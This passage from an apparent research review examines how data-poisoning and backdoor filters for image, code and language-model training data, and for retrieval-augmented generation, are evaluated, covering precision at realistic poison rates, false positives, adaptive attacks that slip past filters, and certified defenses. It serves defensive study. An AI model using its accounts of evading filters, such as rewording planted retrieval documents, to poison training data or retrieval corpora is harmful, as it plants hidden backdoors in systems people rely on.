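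| 250 | 5% | 238 | 49,988 | 0.5% |
| 250 | 1% | 238 | 9,998 | 2.3% |
| 250 | 0.1% | 238 | 1,000 | 19.2% |
| 250 | 0.01% | 238 | 100 | 70.4% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |

With 250 poisoned documents and a 1% FPR, raising the TPR to 100% would increase precision only from 2.3% to 2.4%. A test with 10% poison doesn't reveal this low precision, because the same filter then has a precision of 91%.

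Realistic poison rates for web-scale data are low. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of such a dataset costs about $10, while poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000. The data can also be much larger than a million documents. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents, and at that size the example filter would flag about 6,500 clean documents for every poisoned one.

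How much this matters depends on what the defender does with flagged documents. If the defender deletes them automatically, the filter removes 95% of the poison and 1% of the data. That may be worthwhile, since Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and the filter leaves only 12. But if staff have to investigate every flag, or if the defender bans the people who contributed flagged documents, a precision of 2.3% is a serious problem.

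Papers also define these measures differently. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses "FPR" for the share of flagged samples that are clean. By that definition, the example filter has an FPR of 97.7%, not 1%.

### Why accuracy and AUROC can mislead

A filter that flags nothing classifies 99.975% of the documents in the example correctly. The filter with a 95% TPR and a 1% FPR classifies 99.0% correctly, so the filter that catches no poison scores higher on accuracy.

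AUROC can mislead because it covers every threshold, including many that no defender would use. Suppose all the poisoned documents rank just below the most suspicious 1% of clean ones. The AUROC is 0.99, but the defender would have to delete about 10,000 clean documents before catching any poison.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports results for Spectral Signatures on 4,708 chest X-rays, 235 of them poisoned. The detector had an AUROC of 0.941, which the testing software labeled "excellent", but only 31.1% of the 235 images the detector ranked as most suspicious were poisoned.

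Researchers have had the same problem with membership inference, which is working out whether a sample was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve on a logarithmic scale. It describes FPRs between 3% and 40% as too high to be meaningful in practice, a range that includes the 5% common in tests of poison filters. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two methods both have an AUROC of about 0.81, but one fails at low FPRs.

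*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate doesn't account for how rare the target samples are. A tester should therefore also report precision at a realistic poison rate.

For tasks such as dataset cleansing, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes fixing the false negative rate at a low value and reporting how many negatives the method correctly identifies. Fixing this rate instead of the false positive rate makes sense when a small amount of poison left in the data is enough for the attack to work.

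Knowing how many documents the attacker can plant can help the defender decide whether to limit false positives or false negatives. Suppose a backdoor fails when only 100 poisoned documents remain after filtering. If the attacker can plant only 250, a TPR of 60% is enough, so the defender can choose a strict threshold with few false positives. If the attacker can plant 25,000, the TPR has to be at least 99.6%.

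### Setting the threshold without seeing the poison

A tester who knows which samples are poisoned could choose the threshold that best separates them from the clean ones, but a real defender can't. Testers also use this knowledge less directly when they set Spectral Signatures to remove 1.5 times the true number of poisoned samples.

Le and colleagues object to this practice in their study of backdoors in models that summarize computer code. They instead removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data and varied how many directions in feature space the filter examined. For one backdoor at a 5% poison rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.29% under the best settings and 100% under the usual ones.

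But they found the best settings by measuring each attack's ASR, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger. The best number of directions also depended on the poison rate, and was higher at 1% poison than at 5% or 10%. So 4.29% is what a well-informed defender could achieve. Part of the improvement may also come from deleting more data, since the usual rule would have removed only 7.5%.

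The poison rate can even change whether a high score indicates poisoned or clean data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* tested a score called LID, which is based on the distances between a sample and its nearest neighbors. Poisoned samples tended to have high scores at low poison rates, but at 10% poison they all had low scores, and the AUC fell to 0.0. A threshold tuned at one poison rate could therefore remove the wrong samples at another.

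One solution is to set the threshold on separate clean data, for example at the score that only 0.1% of clean samples exceed. This works only if the clean data resembles the data the filter will process in use. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for finished models, with a threshold set at the highest score among held-out clean models. It had no false positives until the researchers tried clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The original test could not have revealed this problem because itSused only models trained one way. Rescaling the scores fixed it.

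### Running the filter on clean data

The simplest way to measure the harm from false positives is to run the filter on data with no poison, retrain the model and measure its accuracy. Qi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Clean data removed | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 15.0% | 90.9% |
| SPECTRE | 1.5% | 91.6% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 92.0% |
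| SCAn | 0% | 92.0% |

The 15% matches the usual rule with an assumed 500 poisoned images, which would remove 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 of the 50,000. It doesn't mean that 15% of the images looked suspicious. SPECTRE would remove 750 from only one class, or 1.5% of the dataset. In Qi and colleagues' main attack tests, which assumed 150 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures removed less than 5% of the clean data.

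Any filter that always removes a fixed share has a built-in cost. If it removes a fraction $q$ of the dataset, its FPR is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{q - \pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{1 - \pi}.$$

With no poison, the FPR equals $q$, however good the scores are, as with the 5% rule that Koh and colleagues used.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, propose BaDLoss, a filter that always removes 40% of the training data. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with several backdoors at once and about 8% of the data poisoned. Even if the filter catches all the poison in this setting, it also deletes about 35% of the clean images. The average attack success rate was 7.98% with BaDLoss, compared with 64.48% for the other defenses, and the researchers report only a small loss of accuracy.

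Filters can evidently remove a lot of CIFAR-10 training data without much harm, up to a point. Another filter in the same study lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 but removed so much data that accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

Filters can be much more selective when the defender knows what the attacker is targeting. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes a filter that used this information to neutralize one image-poisoning attack while removing an average of at most 0.26% of the clean data. Such a filter could help a defender investigate a known incident, but the result provides little evidence about how much clean data routine filtering would remove.

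A no-attack test needs several training runs. Tamang ran Activation Clustering on clean CIFAR-10 data with five random seeds. It flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 images (3.46%) and 1,499 images (3.00%) in the other two. Tamang doesn't know why, but suggests that some networks may happen to group near-duplicates or visually similar images together. If two in five runs produce false positives, a test with three runs would miss them about 22% of the time. The zero for Activation Clustering in Qi and colleagues' test is an average over three runs, though with a different network.

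Testing on more images wouldn't make up for too few training runs, because these false positives come in large groups. A filter may flag nothing in tens of thousands of images and then flag over a thousand when the network is retrained.

An FPR of zero can also mean the filter has stopped working. Like Qi and colleagues, Tamang had Activation Clustering ignore any cluster that made up more than 35% of its class. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, poison made up half of the target class, and the filter flagged none of the 50,000 images. The backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. The 35% rule probably explains why the filter flagged nothing, though Tamang didn't confirm that the ignored cluster held the poison.

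### Which clean samples a filter removes

Losing 1% of a dataset at random would rarely matter, but filters look for unusual samples, some of which are valuable. Li and colleagues warn that harmless examples of rare things can have extreme scores on the features their filter uses. Partly for this reason, the filter requires several rankings to agree, but it still removed data when there was no poison.

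A rule that removes the same number of images from every class can discard a large share of the small ones. On GTSRB, whose traffic-sign classes vary greatly in size, Spectral Signatures removed between 17.8% and 25.4% of the clean data in Qi and colleagues' tests. At an assumed poison rate of 0.3%, it removes 0.45% of the dataset from every class. A class with 4.5% of the images would lose a tenth of them, while a class with 0.9% would lose half.

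*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that some clean samples have training losses as low as those of poisoned ones, so a fixed threshold can't separate the two precisely. A filter that removes low-loss samples would probably also remove clean examples that are easy to learn, while one that removes high-loss samples would remove difficult or rare ones.

Le and colleagues examined the clean code that Spectral Signatures flagged by mistake. The flagged clean functions were shorter on average than the poisoned functions it missed when the features came from the model CodeBERT, but longer when they came from CodeT5. The choice of model therefore seems to affect which clean code the filter removes. Le and colleagues don't report the average length of the clean code that the filter kept, so we can't tell whether the flagged functions were unusual in length.

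Average accuracy can hide this damage. If a group makes up 0.5% of the test data and the model's accuracy on it falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Testers should therefore report how much data the filter removes from each class, language or source, and how accurate the retrained model is on each. For comparison, they should also train a model after deleting the same number of samples at random. A larger loss of accuracy with the filter would mean that the data it removed was more valuable than average.

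### Human review and deployed filters

Human reviewers could restore clean samples that a filter has flagged. At one minute per document, checking the 10,235 flags in the earlier example would take about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. Checking the flags from a corpus of 155 million documents would take about 13 years. Koh and colleagues assume that the data is too large for people to inspect.

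Reviewers may also fail to recognize the poison. Le and colleagues cite an experiment on poisoned code in which people identified only 4.45% of the poisoned samples. If reviewers did no better in the example, they would recognize about 11 of the 238 flagged poisoned documents and put the other 227 back. With the 12 that the filter missed, the dataset would then contain about 239 of the original 250. Because review can restore most of the poison that a filter flags, a tester should measure the ASR both before and after review.

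There is little evidence about how much harm false positives do in practice. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) notes that false positives are expensive for security companies because they disrupt clients' work and usually need prompt investigation. But these are false alarms from the finished malware detector, not from a filter on its training data.

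None of these studies gives a false-positive rate for a poison filter in a company's working data pipeline, and Tamang lists a pilot deployment as future work. The closest figure is from Zhang and colleagues, who tested a public code-cleaning pipeline that discarded 5.0% of real source code. Because that pipeline mostly checks format, the figure suggests how much data developers accept losing for quality, but it doesn't show how much more a poison filter would discard.

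### Removing more poison doesn't always reduce the harm

A defender might accept these drawbacks in return for a high TPR, but the TPR does not reliably predict the ASR, as the earlier comparison of two backdoors, ISSBA and TaCT, showed. The next table covers the six older attacks on which Qi and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures, including those two. Each attack used 150 poisoned images.

| Attack | Poison removed | Poisoned images left | ASR without a filter | ASR after filtering |
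|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (small patch) | 98.0% | 3 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| CL (clean-label) | 94.4% | 8 | 93.6% | 40.8% |
| Dynamic (trigger varies between images) | 87.8% | 18 | 97.5% | 72.4% |
| ISSBA (trigger varies between images) | 63.5% | 55 | 95.3% | 1.1% |
| TaCT (works on one source class) | 62.9% | 56 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Blend (faint overlaid image) | 53.8% | 69 | 89.0% | 58.6% |

The filter removed a far larger share of the poison for the Dynamic backdoor than for ISSBA, but after retraining Dynamic still worked 72.4% of the time and ISSBA almost never did. Comparing only the removal rates would have led to the wrong conclusion about which backdoor the filter had stopped.

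Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.8% to 86.1% in the Dynamic test, but by at most 0.4 points for the other five attacks, so something else may have gone wrong in the Dynamic test. However, TaCT shows the same mismatch without an unusual drop in accuracy.

Averages can also hide differences between runs. Over three runs, Activation Clustering removed an average of 33.3% of the clean-label poison, and the attack success rate after filtering averaged 62.2%. We would expect these averages if the filter had removed all the poison in one run and none in the other two. If so, a defender would have had a one-in-three chance of full protection, rather than a filter that removed a third of the poison every time.

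Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) after filtering requires retraining, which takes a lot of compute. Le and colleagues used 1,260 hours of GPU time to test 252 combinations of attacks and filter settings. They then checked whether the true positive rate (TPR), which takes less compute to measure, could have predicted the results. The rank correlation between the TPR and the filter's success in lowering the ASR was 0.311 overall, 0.863 at a 1% poison rate, and close to zero at 5% and 10%.

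The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted success better, with a correlation of 0.761. This makes sense when poison rates differ, because missing 10% of the poison leaves ten times as much behind at a 10% poison rate as at 1%. But when the poison rate is fixed and the filters always remove about the same amount of data, the two measures should rank filters almost identically. Yet Le and colleagues report correlations of –0.045 and 0.569 at 5% poison, which is hard to explain.

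Their ASR also counts an attack as stopped if the filter catches the triggered input at test time, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning the training data. The measure that takes less compute may help a tester decide which settings to try first, but it can't replace retraining.

### Attacks that make the filter discard good data

An attacker can also plant samples that make genuine ones look suspicious, so that the defender deletes good data. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that leaving such attacks out of their tests favored the defender.

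Some filters seem especially vulnerable to attackers who want clean data deleted. If someone flooded a dataset with posts naming a rival's product, the word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues tested might also delete genuine reviews of that product. Their language-model judge, which looks for suspicious themes, could delete them too. If a filter removes a fixed share of the data, the attacker can't increase the total amount removed but may be able to influence which samples the filter removes.

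The usual measures would miss such an attack. The attacker doesn't need the planted samples to get past the filter, so the filter could have a TPR of 100% and still do what the attacker wants.

The closest evidence comes from malware detection, where developers often take training labels from antivirus tools or crowdsourcing platforms. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes how an attacker could get harmless Android apps mislabeled as malicious, so that detectors trained on those labels falsely flag apps the attacker chose. It warns that governments could use this method to censor legitimate software. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) calls this kind of attack "defamation". In that paper, the attacker submits altered files to a public labeling service and sees the resulting labels, but knows nothing about the detector later trained on them.

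Both papers concern false labels that mislead a trained detector, so they don't show how well samples meant to cause false positives would work against a poison filter. They do show that attackers may have a reason to cause false positives and a way to get such samples into training data.

To test whether an attacker's samples cause the filter to remove clean data, a tester could run the filter on the same clean data with and without those samples, and count the clean samples it removes only when the attacker's samples are present. The tester should then retrain the model and measure its performance on the group the attacker targeted. As a control, the tester could delete the same number of samples at random.

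A defender could limit the damage by refusing to delete more than a set share of any group. But if an attacker poisoned most of a group, the limit could protect the poison, as the 35% rule seems to have done in Tamang's test.

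## What surveys of published defenses show about testing practice

A filter's designers usually decide for themselves whether to test it on clean data or against an adaptive attacker. Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025 to measure how often researchers run such tests. They then re-ran some of the defenses under the same conditions.

### What the papers tested

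The survey covers 48 papers from four leading security conferences and 133 from five leading AI conferences. Abad and colleagues added two defenses published elsewhere, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because so many of the other papers used them for comparison. For each paper, they recorded the datasets, networks, attacks and poison rates, whether the code was public, and what the attacker and defender knew. They also recorded whether the researchers had tested the defense against an adaptive attacker and whether they had run it with no attack present.

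Nearly 60% of these defenses work on a finished model, 33% change the training process, and fewer than 5% clean the data before training. The last figure slightly undercounts data filters, because Abad and colleagues class Spectral Signatures, a filter, as a training-stage defense. Even so, the survey's percentages on testing mostly describe defenses that inspect or repair models.

A typical paper used three datasets, one to three kinds of network and at most five attacks. Researchers tested over 73% of the defenses on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, though Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% used only those two. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes. None of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021, and only nine papers measured how stealthy their attacks were.

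Most papers didn't discuss what the defense does to a clean model, although more now do. About 48% of the AI papers and 39% of the security papers reported clean accuracy. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a defense that lowered the attack success rate did so by ruining the model.

### Most papers or almost none?

About 58% of the papers, or roughly 106, considered an adaptive attacker. The share was 55% at the AI conferences and 67% at the security conferences. Yet Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about them.

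Both statements could be true if the 58% includes any attempt at an adaptive attack and "almost never" refers only to thorough ones. Abad and colleagues don't explain the difference or set a minimum standard for what counts as an adaptive attack, so the 58% is best read as an upper limit on the share of papers that ran a good adaptive test.

Some researchers have a good reason to skip the test. For example, the defense in Wang and Feizi's paper on time budgets, one of the 183, relies on a proof that covers every attack within the stated limits.

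The survey's own experiments can't show how the defenses would do against a good adaptive attack. The introduction mentions re-testing against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", but Abad and colleagues used five static attacks from papers published between 2017 and 2023 and didn't tailor any of them to the defenses.

### Nearly 3,000 re-runs

Abad and colleagues tested 16 defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network architectures. They poisoned 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing time.

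On ImageNet, most of the defenses failed, either because the backdoor still worked or because the model lost most of its accuracy. The exception was Meta-Sift, a data filter that selects a subset of the training data it classifies as clean. It kept clean accuracy at about 71%, close to that of an undefended model, and the average attack success rate never exceeded 1.4%.

Some of the failures had little to do with attackers. NAD, a method for repairing finished models, left ImageNet models with 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, even when no data was poisoned. A model that gives every image the same label has 0.1% accuracy, and its ASR is 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% otherwise. This probably explains why NAD's average ASR was close to 50% at every poison rate, including zero.

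Spectral Signatures also left models with only 14% to 16% accuracy on poisoned ImageNet data. At a 0.5% poison rate, its usual rule removes less than 1% of the data. That is too little to explain such a large drop in accuracy, so something else probably went wrong.

Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default settings in its public code and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. The ImageNet results are good evidence that default settings don't carry over to a large dataset, but much weaker evidence that the methods themselves can't work there.

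Only three of the 16 defenses are mainly filters for training data. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, averaged over networks and attacks.

| Filter | Clean accuracy with no poison | ASR, 0.5% poison | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% | ASR, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – | – | – | – |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | 69.2% | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% |
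| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |

Meta-Sift, the best defense on ImageNet, was unusable on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell to 12.6% with no attack. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so the subset Meta-Sift selected may have been too small to train on. Its ImageNet result covers only three attacks, because the other two didn't work on ImageNet even without a defense. All three relabel the images they alter, which creates a mismatch between image and label that a filter could detect.

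Results also varied between identical runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defense. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses, so a single run could make one of these defenses look either effective or useless.

### Eleven recommendations

Abad and colleagues make the following recommendations to researchers:

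- Publish source code with every defense and every attack.
- Work more on defenses that act before or during training.
- Choose datasets, networks, attacks and rival defenses for their variety rather than their number.
- Combine general defenses with ones built for a particular kind of data.
- Include attacks that are stealthy in different ways, for example in the pixels, the internal features or the model's weights.
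- Report how long the defense takes compared with no defense on the same hardware.
- Report clean accuracy when the defense runs and there is no backdoor.
- Test against simple attacks as well as worst-case and adaptive ones, since a defense that stops a hard attack can fail on an easy one.
- Tune and check the defense on several datasets.
- Repeat each experiment and report how much the results vary.
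- Agree on standard test procedures.

An appendix also recommends that researchers put equal effort into tuning each defense they compare, and that the field keep a public list of baseline results. It recommends always testing defenses against an adaptive attacker, but doesn't specify what that attacker should do. Three papers from 2026 show how much the attacker's behavior can vary.

### Three teams attack their own defenses

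The filter in *GradSentry* screens data for fine-tuning language models. For each sample, it computes the gradient of the training loss for the model's last layer, a matrix that shows how training on the sample would change that layer. It then checks whether the change is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ be the matrix's $k = 16$ largest singular values, which measure the size of the change in each main direction, and let $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_l \sigma_l$. The score is

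$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j.$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. The designers expected poisoned samples to score high because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from each one.

The filter caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four static attacks. With no poison, it kept 97.2% of the data on average, compared with 73.4% and 79.4% for two clustering filters. It did worse than average on WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, where it discarded 10.6% of the clean data. When 10% of WebQA was poisoned, more than 40% of the samples the filter flagged were clean.

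In the designers' adaptive test, the attacker knew the filter's score, threshold rule and layer. To make the poison look more ordinary, the attacker added routine sentences to the question and put the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious ending. The filter still caught all of the poison.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, studied data poisoning attacks on models that summarize text. The attacks have no trigger and make all of a model's summaries more likely to be toxic, biased, factually wrong or opposite in tone to the original. The paper's filter estimates how much each training sample influenced the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents, then checks the most influential 20% for signs of tampering.

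In one adaptive test, the poison was split evenly among high, medium and low influence, and the filter's recall (TPR) fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. In another test, the attacker mixed all four kinds of poison, and recall fell only to 85.9%.

The third defense, *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents and uses them to answer a question. It screens those documents rather than training data, but its designers faced the same testing problem. The defense screens for suspicious documents, ranks documents by trustworthiness, and takes a vote among three language models. The researchers tested it against a published attack that plants five false documents for each of 100 questions. On a collection of 2.7 million passages, the defense cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 79% to 1%.

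The original false documents began with the exact question they were meant to answer. Mohanty and colleagues then removed the question and added an ordinary title. All 500 adaptive versions passed the first stage, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defense and 56% without it. On a second collection, the rates were 85% with the defense and 86% without it.

| | Gradient filter | Summarization filter | Retrieval filter |
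|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knew | Score, threshold rule and layer | That the filter ranks samples by influence | That the first stage looks for the exact question |
| Optimized against the detector? | No, changes designed by hand | No, samples spread over three levels of influence | No, two formatting changes |
| Attack's effect without the defense | ASR of 66% to nearly 100% | Not reported for the adapted poison | ASR of 56%, down from 79% (first collection) |
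| Poison budget | 10% of the data | 10% of the data | Five documents per question |
| Result | Filter caught all the poison | Recall fell to 73.8% | Defense gave no protection |

### How to grade an adaptive test

All three tests might count as "considering an adaptive attacker", but they support very different conclusions. The four questions in the table help explain why.

Knowing the detector helps an attacker only if the test lets the attacker act on that knowledge. The attacker in the gradient-filter test knew almost everything about the filter but had to keep the same trigger and malicious ending. That ending, an invitation to click on a link, was also the same in all 16 static tests, so the filter may be good at detecting this ending rather than backdoors in general. The filter's designers think that the link dominates the gradient and that adding text elsewhere can't hide it, so an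 attacker who knew this would change the ending.

**The attack should change the detector's score.** On one dataset, the filter's F1 score was between 99.8% and 99.9% against both the original and the adapted poison, so the changes probably did little to make the poison look ordinary. Mohanty and colleagues handled this step better, using software that scored every adapted document first and stopped the experiment unless all of them fell below the screen's threshold. A tester whose attack fails this check should keep working on the attack, because they would learn little about the detector from a retraining run.

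The *GradSentry* designers describe the stronger test that they didn't run. It would choose the poisoned samples $\tilde D_p$ to solve

$$\min_{\tilde D_p} \sum_{i \in \tilde D_p} \bar H_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{ASR} \ge \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the lowest success rate the attacker would accept. The designers point out that this is hard to do with text, and they limit their claim of robustness to the attacks they tried. That is the right conclusion, but it contradicts their statement, just before it, that any change that keeps the backdoor working also keeps the poison detectable.

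A partial version of the stronger test would have taken little compute. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so a tester could score 1,000 rewordings of one sample in under a minute and retrain the model only on the most promising ones.

**The adapted attack has to keep its effect.** Thota and Nilizadeh don't report how much harm the adapted poison did to an undefended model. This is a serious gap because low-influence samples by definition hardly change the model, so the filter may have missed mainly poison that did little harm. Their other results are consistent with this. Adjusting the model to undo the effects of the detected poison worked almost as well against the adapted attack (89.2%) as against the original (90.5%).

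The reported recall figures probably also overstate how much poison the filter catches. Only the most influential 20% of samples reach the filter's second stage. For one model, that group contained 86% of the poison meant to reverse a summary's tone, yet the reported recall is 93%. Because the filter can't catch poison outside that group, the 93% probably counts only the poison inside it, which would make the overall recall about 80%. The 73.8% figure would also leave out any poison that the influence ranking missed, and the adaptive attack was designed to make the ranking miss poison.

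It is also unclear which attacks Thota and Nilizadeh ran. Their introduction lists four adaptive strategies, including two that don't appear in the experiments.

**The poisoning budget should vary.** *GradSentry* tested static attacks at poison rates from 1% to 90% but ran its adaptive attack only at 10%. Thota and Nilizadeh also used only 10% in their adaptive tests. Qi and colleagues' results showed that testing a single budget can easily miss the attacker's best choice. Neither of the 2026 training-data tests let the attacker add anything like the helper images Qi and colleagues used.

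How strong a test attack needs to be depends on whether it succeeds. Mohanty and colleagues call their attacker "adaptive but minimal", since it does no optimization and reuses the earlier attack's false passages word for word. The test even favored the defense, because the planted documents carried a source label that marked them as poisoned, and the second stage used that label to lower their trust score. The attack still succeeded just by leaving out a sentence. Its disadvantages make that result more convincing.

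In the *GradSentry* test, by contrast, the filter survived, so the attack's weaknesses matter a great deal. Surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a filter would survive a strong one. A survey that records adaptive testing only as yes or no doesn't show how strong the attack was or whether it succeeded. Recording the answers to the four questions and the attack's outcome would be more useful.

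### Why designers stop early

A filter's designers are often the best people to attack it because they know it better than anyone, but they also want it to survive. If their first adaptive attack fails, they can report that the filter works and stop, while a successful attack may force them to redesign the filter or give up on publishing. If they fix the filter and rerun the same attack, that attack is now static because it wasn't adapted to the new version.

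Publication adds to the problem because reviewers are probably more willing to accept a defense that survived its designers' attack. Published self-tests are therefore likely to look better than self-tests overall. Abad and colleagues also blame pressure to publish quickly and a lack of clear guidelines. Mohanty and colleagues are an encouraging exception, since their paper's main finding is that their own defense failed.

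More adaptive testing won't fix this if the tests stay as weak as the ones used to evaluate most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

### Code and outside testing

About 80% of the papers in the survey released code, but released code isn't always usable. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tried to test five defenses against nine backdoors. One defense, ABS, was available only as a program that worked on CIFAR-10 with one network, so they could test it against only one backdoor.

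None of the five defenses tested worked against the full range of attacks. ABS looks for a single artificial neuron that activates the backdoor. Veldanda and Garg trained a backdoor that needed both a yellow triangle and a red square in the image, and ABS failed to detect it. STRIP relies on every image with the trigger getting the same label. It missed 99.2% of triggered images when the attacker's label depended on the image's original class.

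These defenses inspect or repair models rather than filter data, but the lesson also applies to data filters. Veldanda and Garg found the weaknesses by identifying what each defense assumed and building a backdoor that broke the assumption. They asked future designers only for "a reasonable attempt" to do the same, and all three 2026 teams could say they had made one.

Designers could make outside attacks easier by releasing their adaptive attack code and poisoned data along with the filter. Outsiders could then check whether the attack lowered the detector's score, and improve the attack instead of starting from scratch. Mohanty and colleagues released their attack check and their results for this purpose.

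A reasonable objection to broad re-testing is that it takes a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues used up a year's computing allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. They suggest a public list of verified results so that researchers don't have to repeat old experiments, much as BackdoorBench provides shared code for running them.

A careful attack on one filter needs far less computing. The whole adaptive test in *GradSentry* covered eight combinations of dataset and attack setting, with fine-tuning sets of at most 5,000 samples. An outside group could repeat it many times with better attacks, and would have no reason to stop at the first attack that failed.

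## What proofs can establish that attack experiments cannot

If outsiders keep attacking a filter and never break it, a better attack may still exist. A proof can rule this out for a stated set of attacks. Let $H$ be the most harm that any attack within the threat model could do. Every attack a tester runs gives a lower limit on $H$, and a certificate gives an upper limit:

$$\text{harm from the best attack tried} \;\le\; H \;\le\; \text{certified harm}.$$

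A successful attack shows conclusively that at least that much harm is possible. A failed attack shows very little, since a different attack could do far more harm. A certificate proves an upper limit on the harm, but that limit may be loose. A proof that test error can't exceed 5% is very informative, but a proof that it can't exceed 90% doesn't mean that any attack could reach 90%.

### A limit for every attack on a fixed filter

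*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) derives both limits for linear classifiers protected by an outlier filter. In the simpler case, the poison can't influence the filter, for example because the defender knows the true class averages. In the earlier notation, the filter accepts samples in the set $F$, and the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned samples to $n$ clean ones. The argument has four steps.

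1. With enough data, the trained model's average loss on the test set is close to its average loss on the clean training data.
2. Loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only raise the total.
3. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so any other model $\theta$ has a total at least as high.
4. The poison adds at most $\epsilon$ times the largest loss that $\theta$ has on any accepted sample.

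Together, these steps give

$$L(\hat\theta; D_{test}) \;\lesssim\; \min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(\theta;x,y) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta;x,y) \right].$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the poisoned samples, so the limit covers every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented. The defender only has to find one model that fits the clean data well and has no large loss on any sample the filter would accept. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any accepted sample. With 3% poison, the limit is $0.05 + 0.03 \times 2 = 0.11$. Under the usual SVM loss, every misclassified sample has a loss of at least 1, so the attacker could make the model misclassify at most about 11% of the test data.

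The limit is approximate because step 1 needs a large dataset and because the argument assumes that the unusual clean samples, which the filter may remove, have little effect on the model.

The search for the best $\theta$ also produces an attack. In each round, it finds the accepted sample that the current model fits worst, adds it to the poison, and adjusts the model to fit both that sample and the clean data. The final model gives the upper limit, and training on the collected poison gives the lower limit. The two limits were often close, so the upper limit was fairly tight and the attack was nearly as strong as possible.

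Even a simple filter protected the image tasks MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, but on the IMDB movie reviews the attack raised test error from 12% to 23% with 3% poison. Koh and colleagues later reached 29% against a different set of filters.

### When the poison can move the filter

If the defender fits the filter on the poisoned data, as most have to, a proof has to cover every accepted set that the poison could produce. This raises the proven limit on damage, and the higher limit reflects a real danger. When Steinhardt and colleagues fitted the filter on the poisoned data, error on MNIST-1-7 reached 40% with 30% poison, although a fixed filter had protected the same task. If the attacker put all of that poison into one of the two classes, it would make up about 37% of the class, enough to move the class average far.

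A defender with a small trusted dataset could therefore gain a lot by estimating the class averages from it. The limit is useful for comparing filters at the design stage, but less useful to someone who holds a suspect dataset, because calculating it requires the clean data.

### A guarantee without a detector

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one network on each, and combines their predictions by vote, without trying to detect the poison. Each sample's content determines its part. For images, the part number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by $k$. An added image therefore reaches only one network, even if the attacker knows the rule. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample gives the attacker full control of that network's vote.

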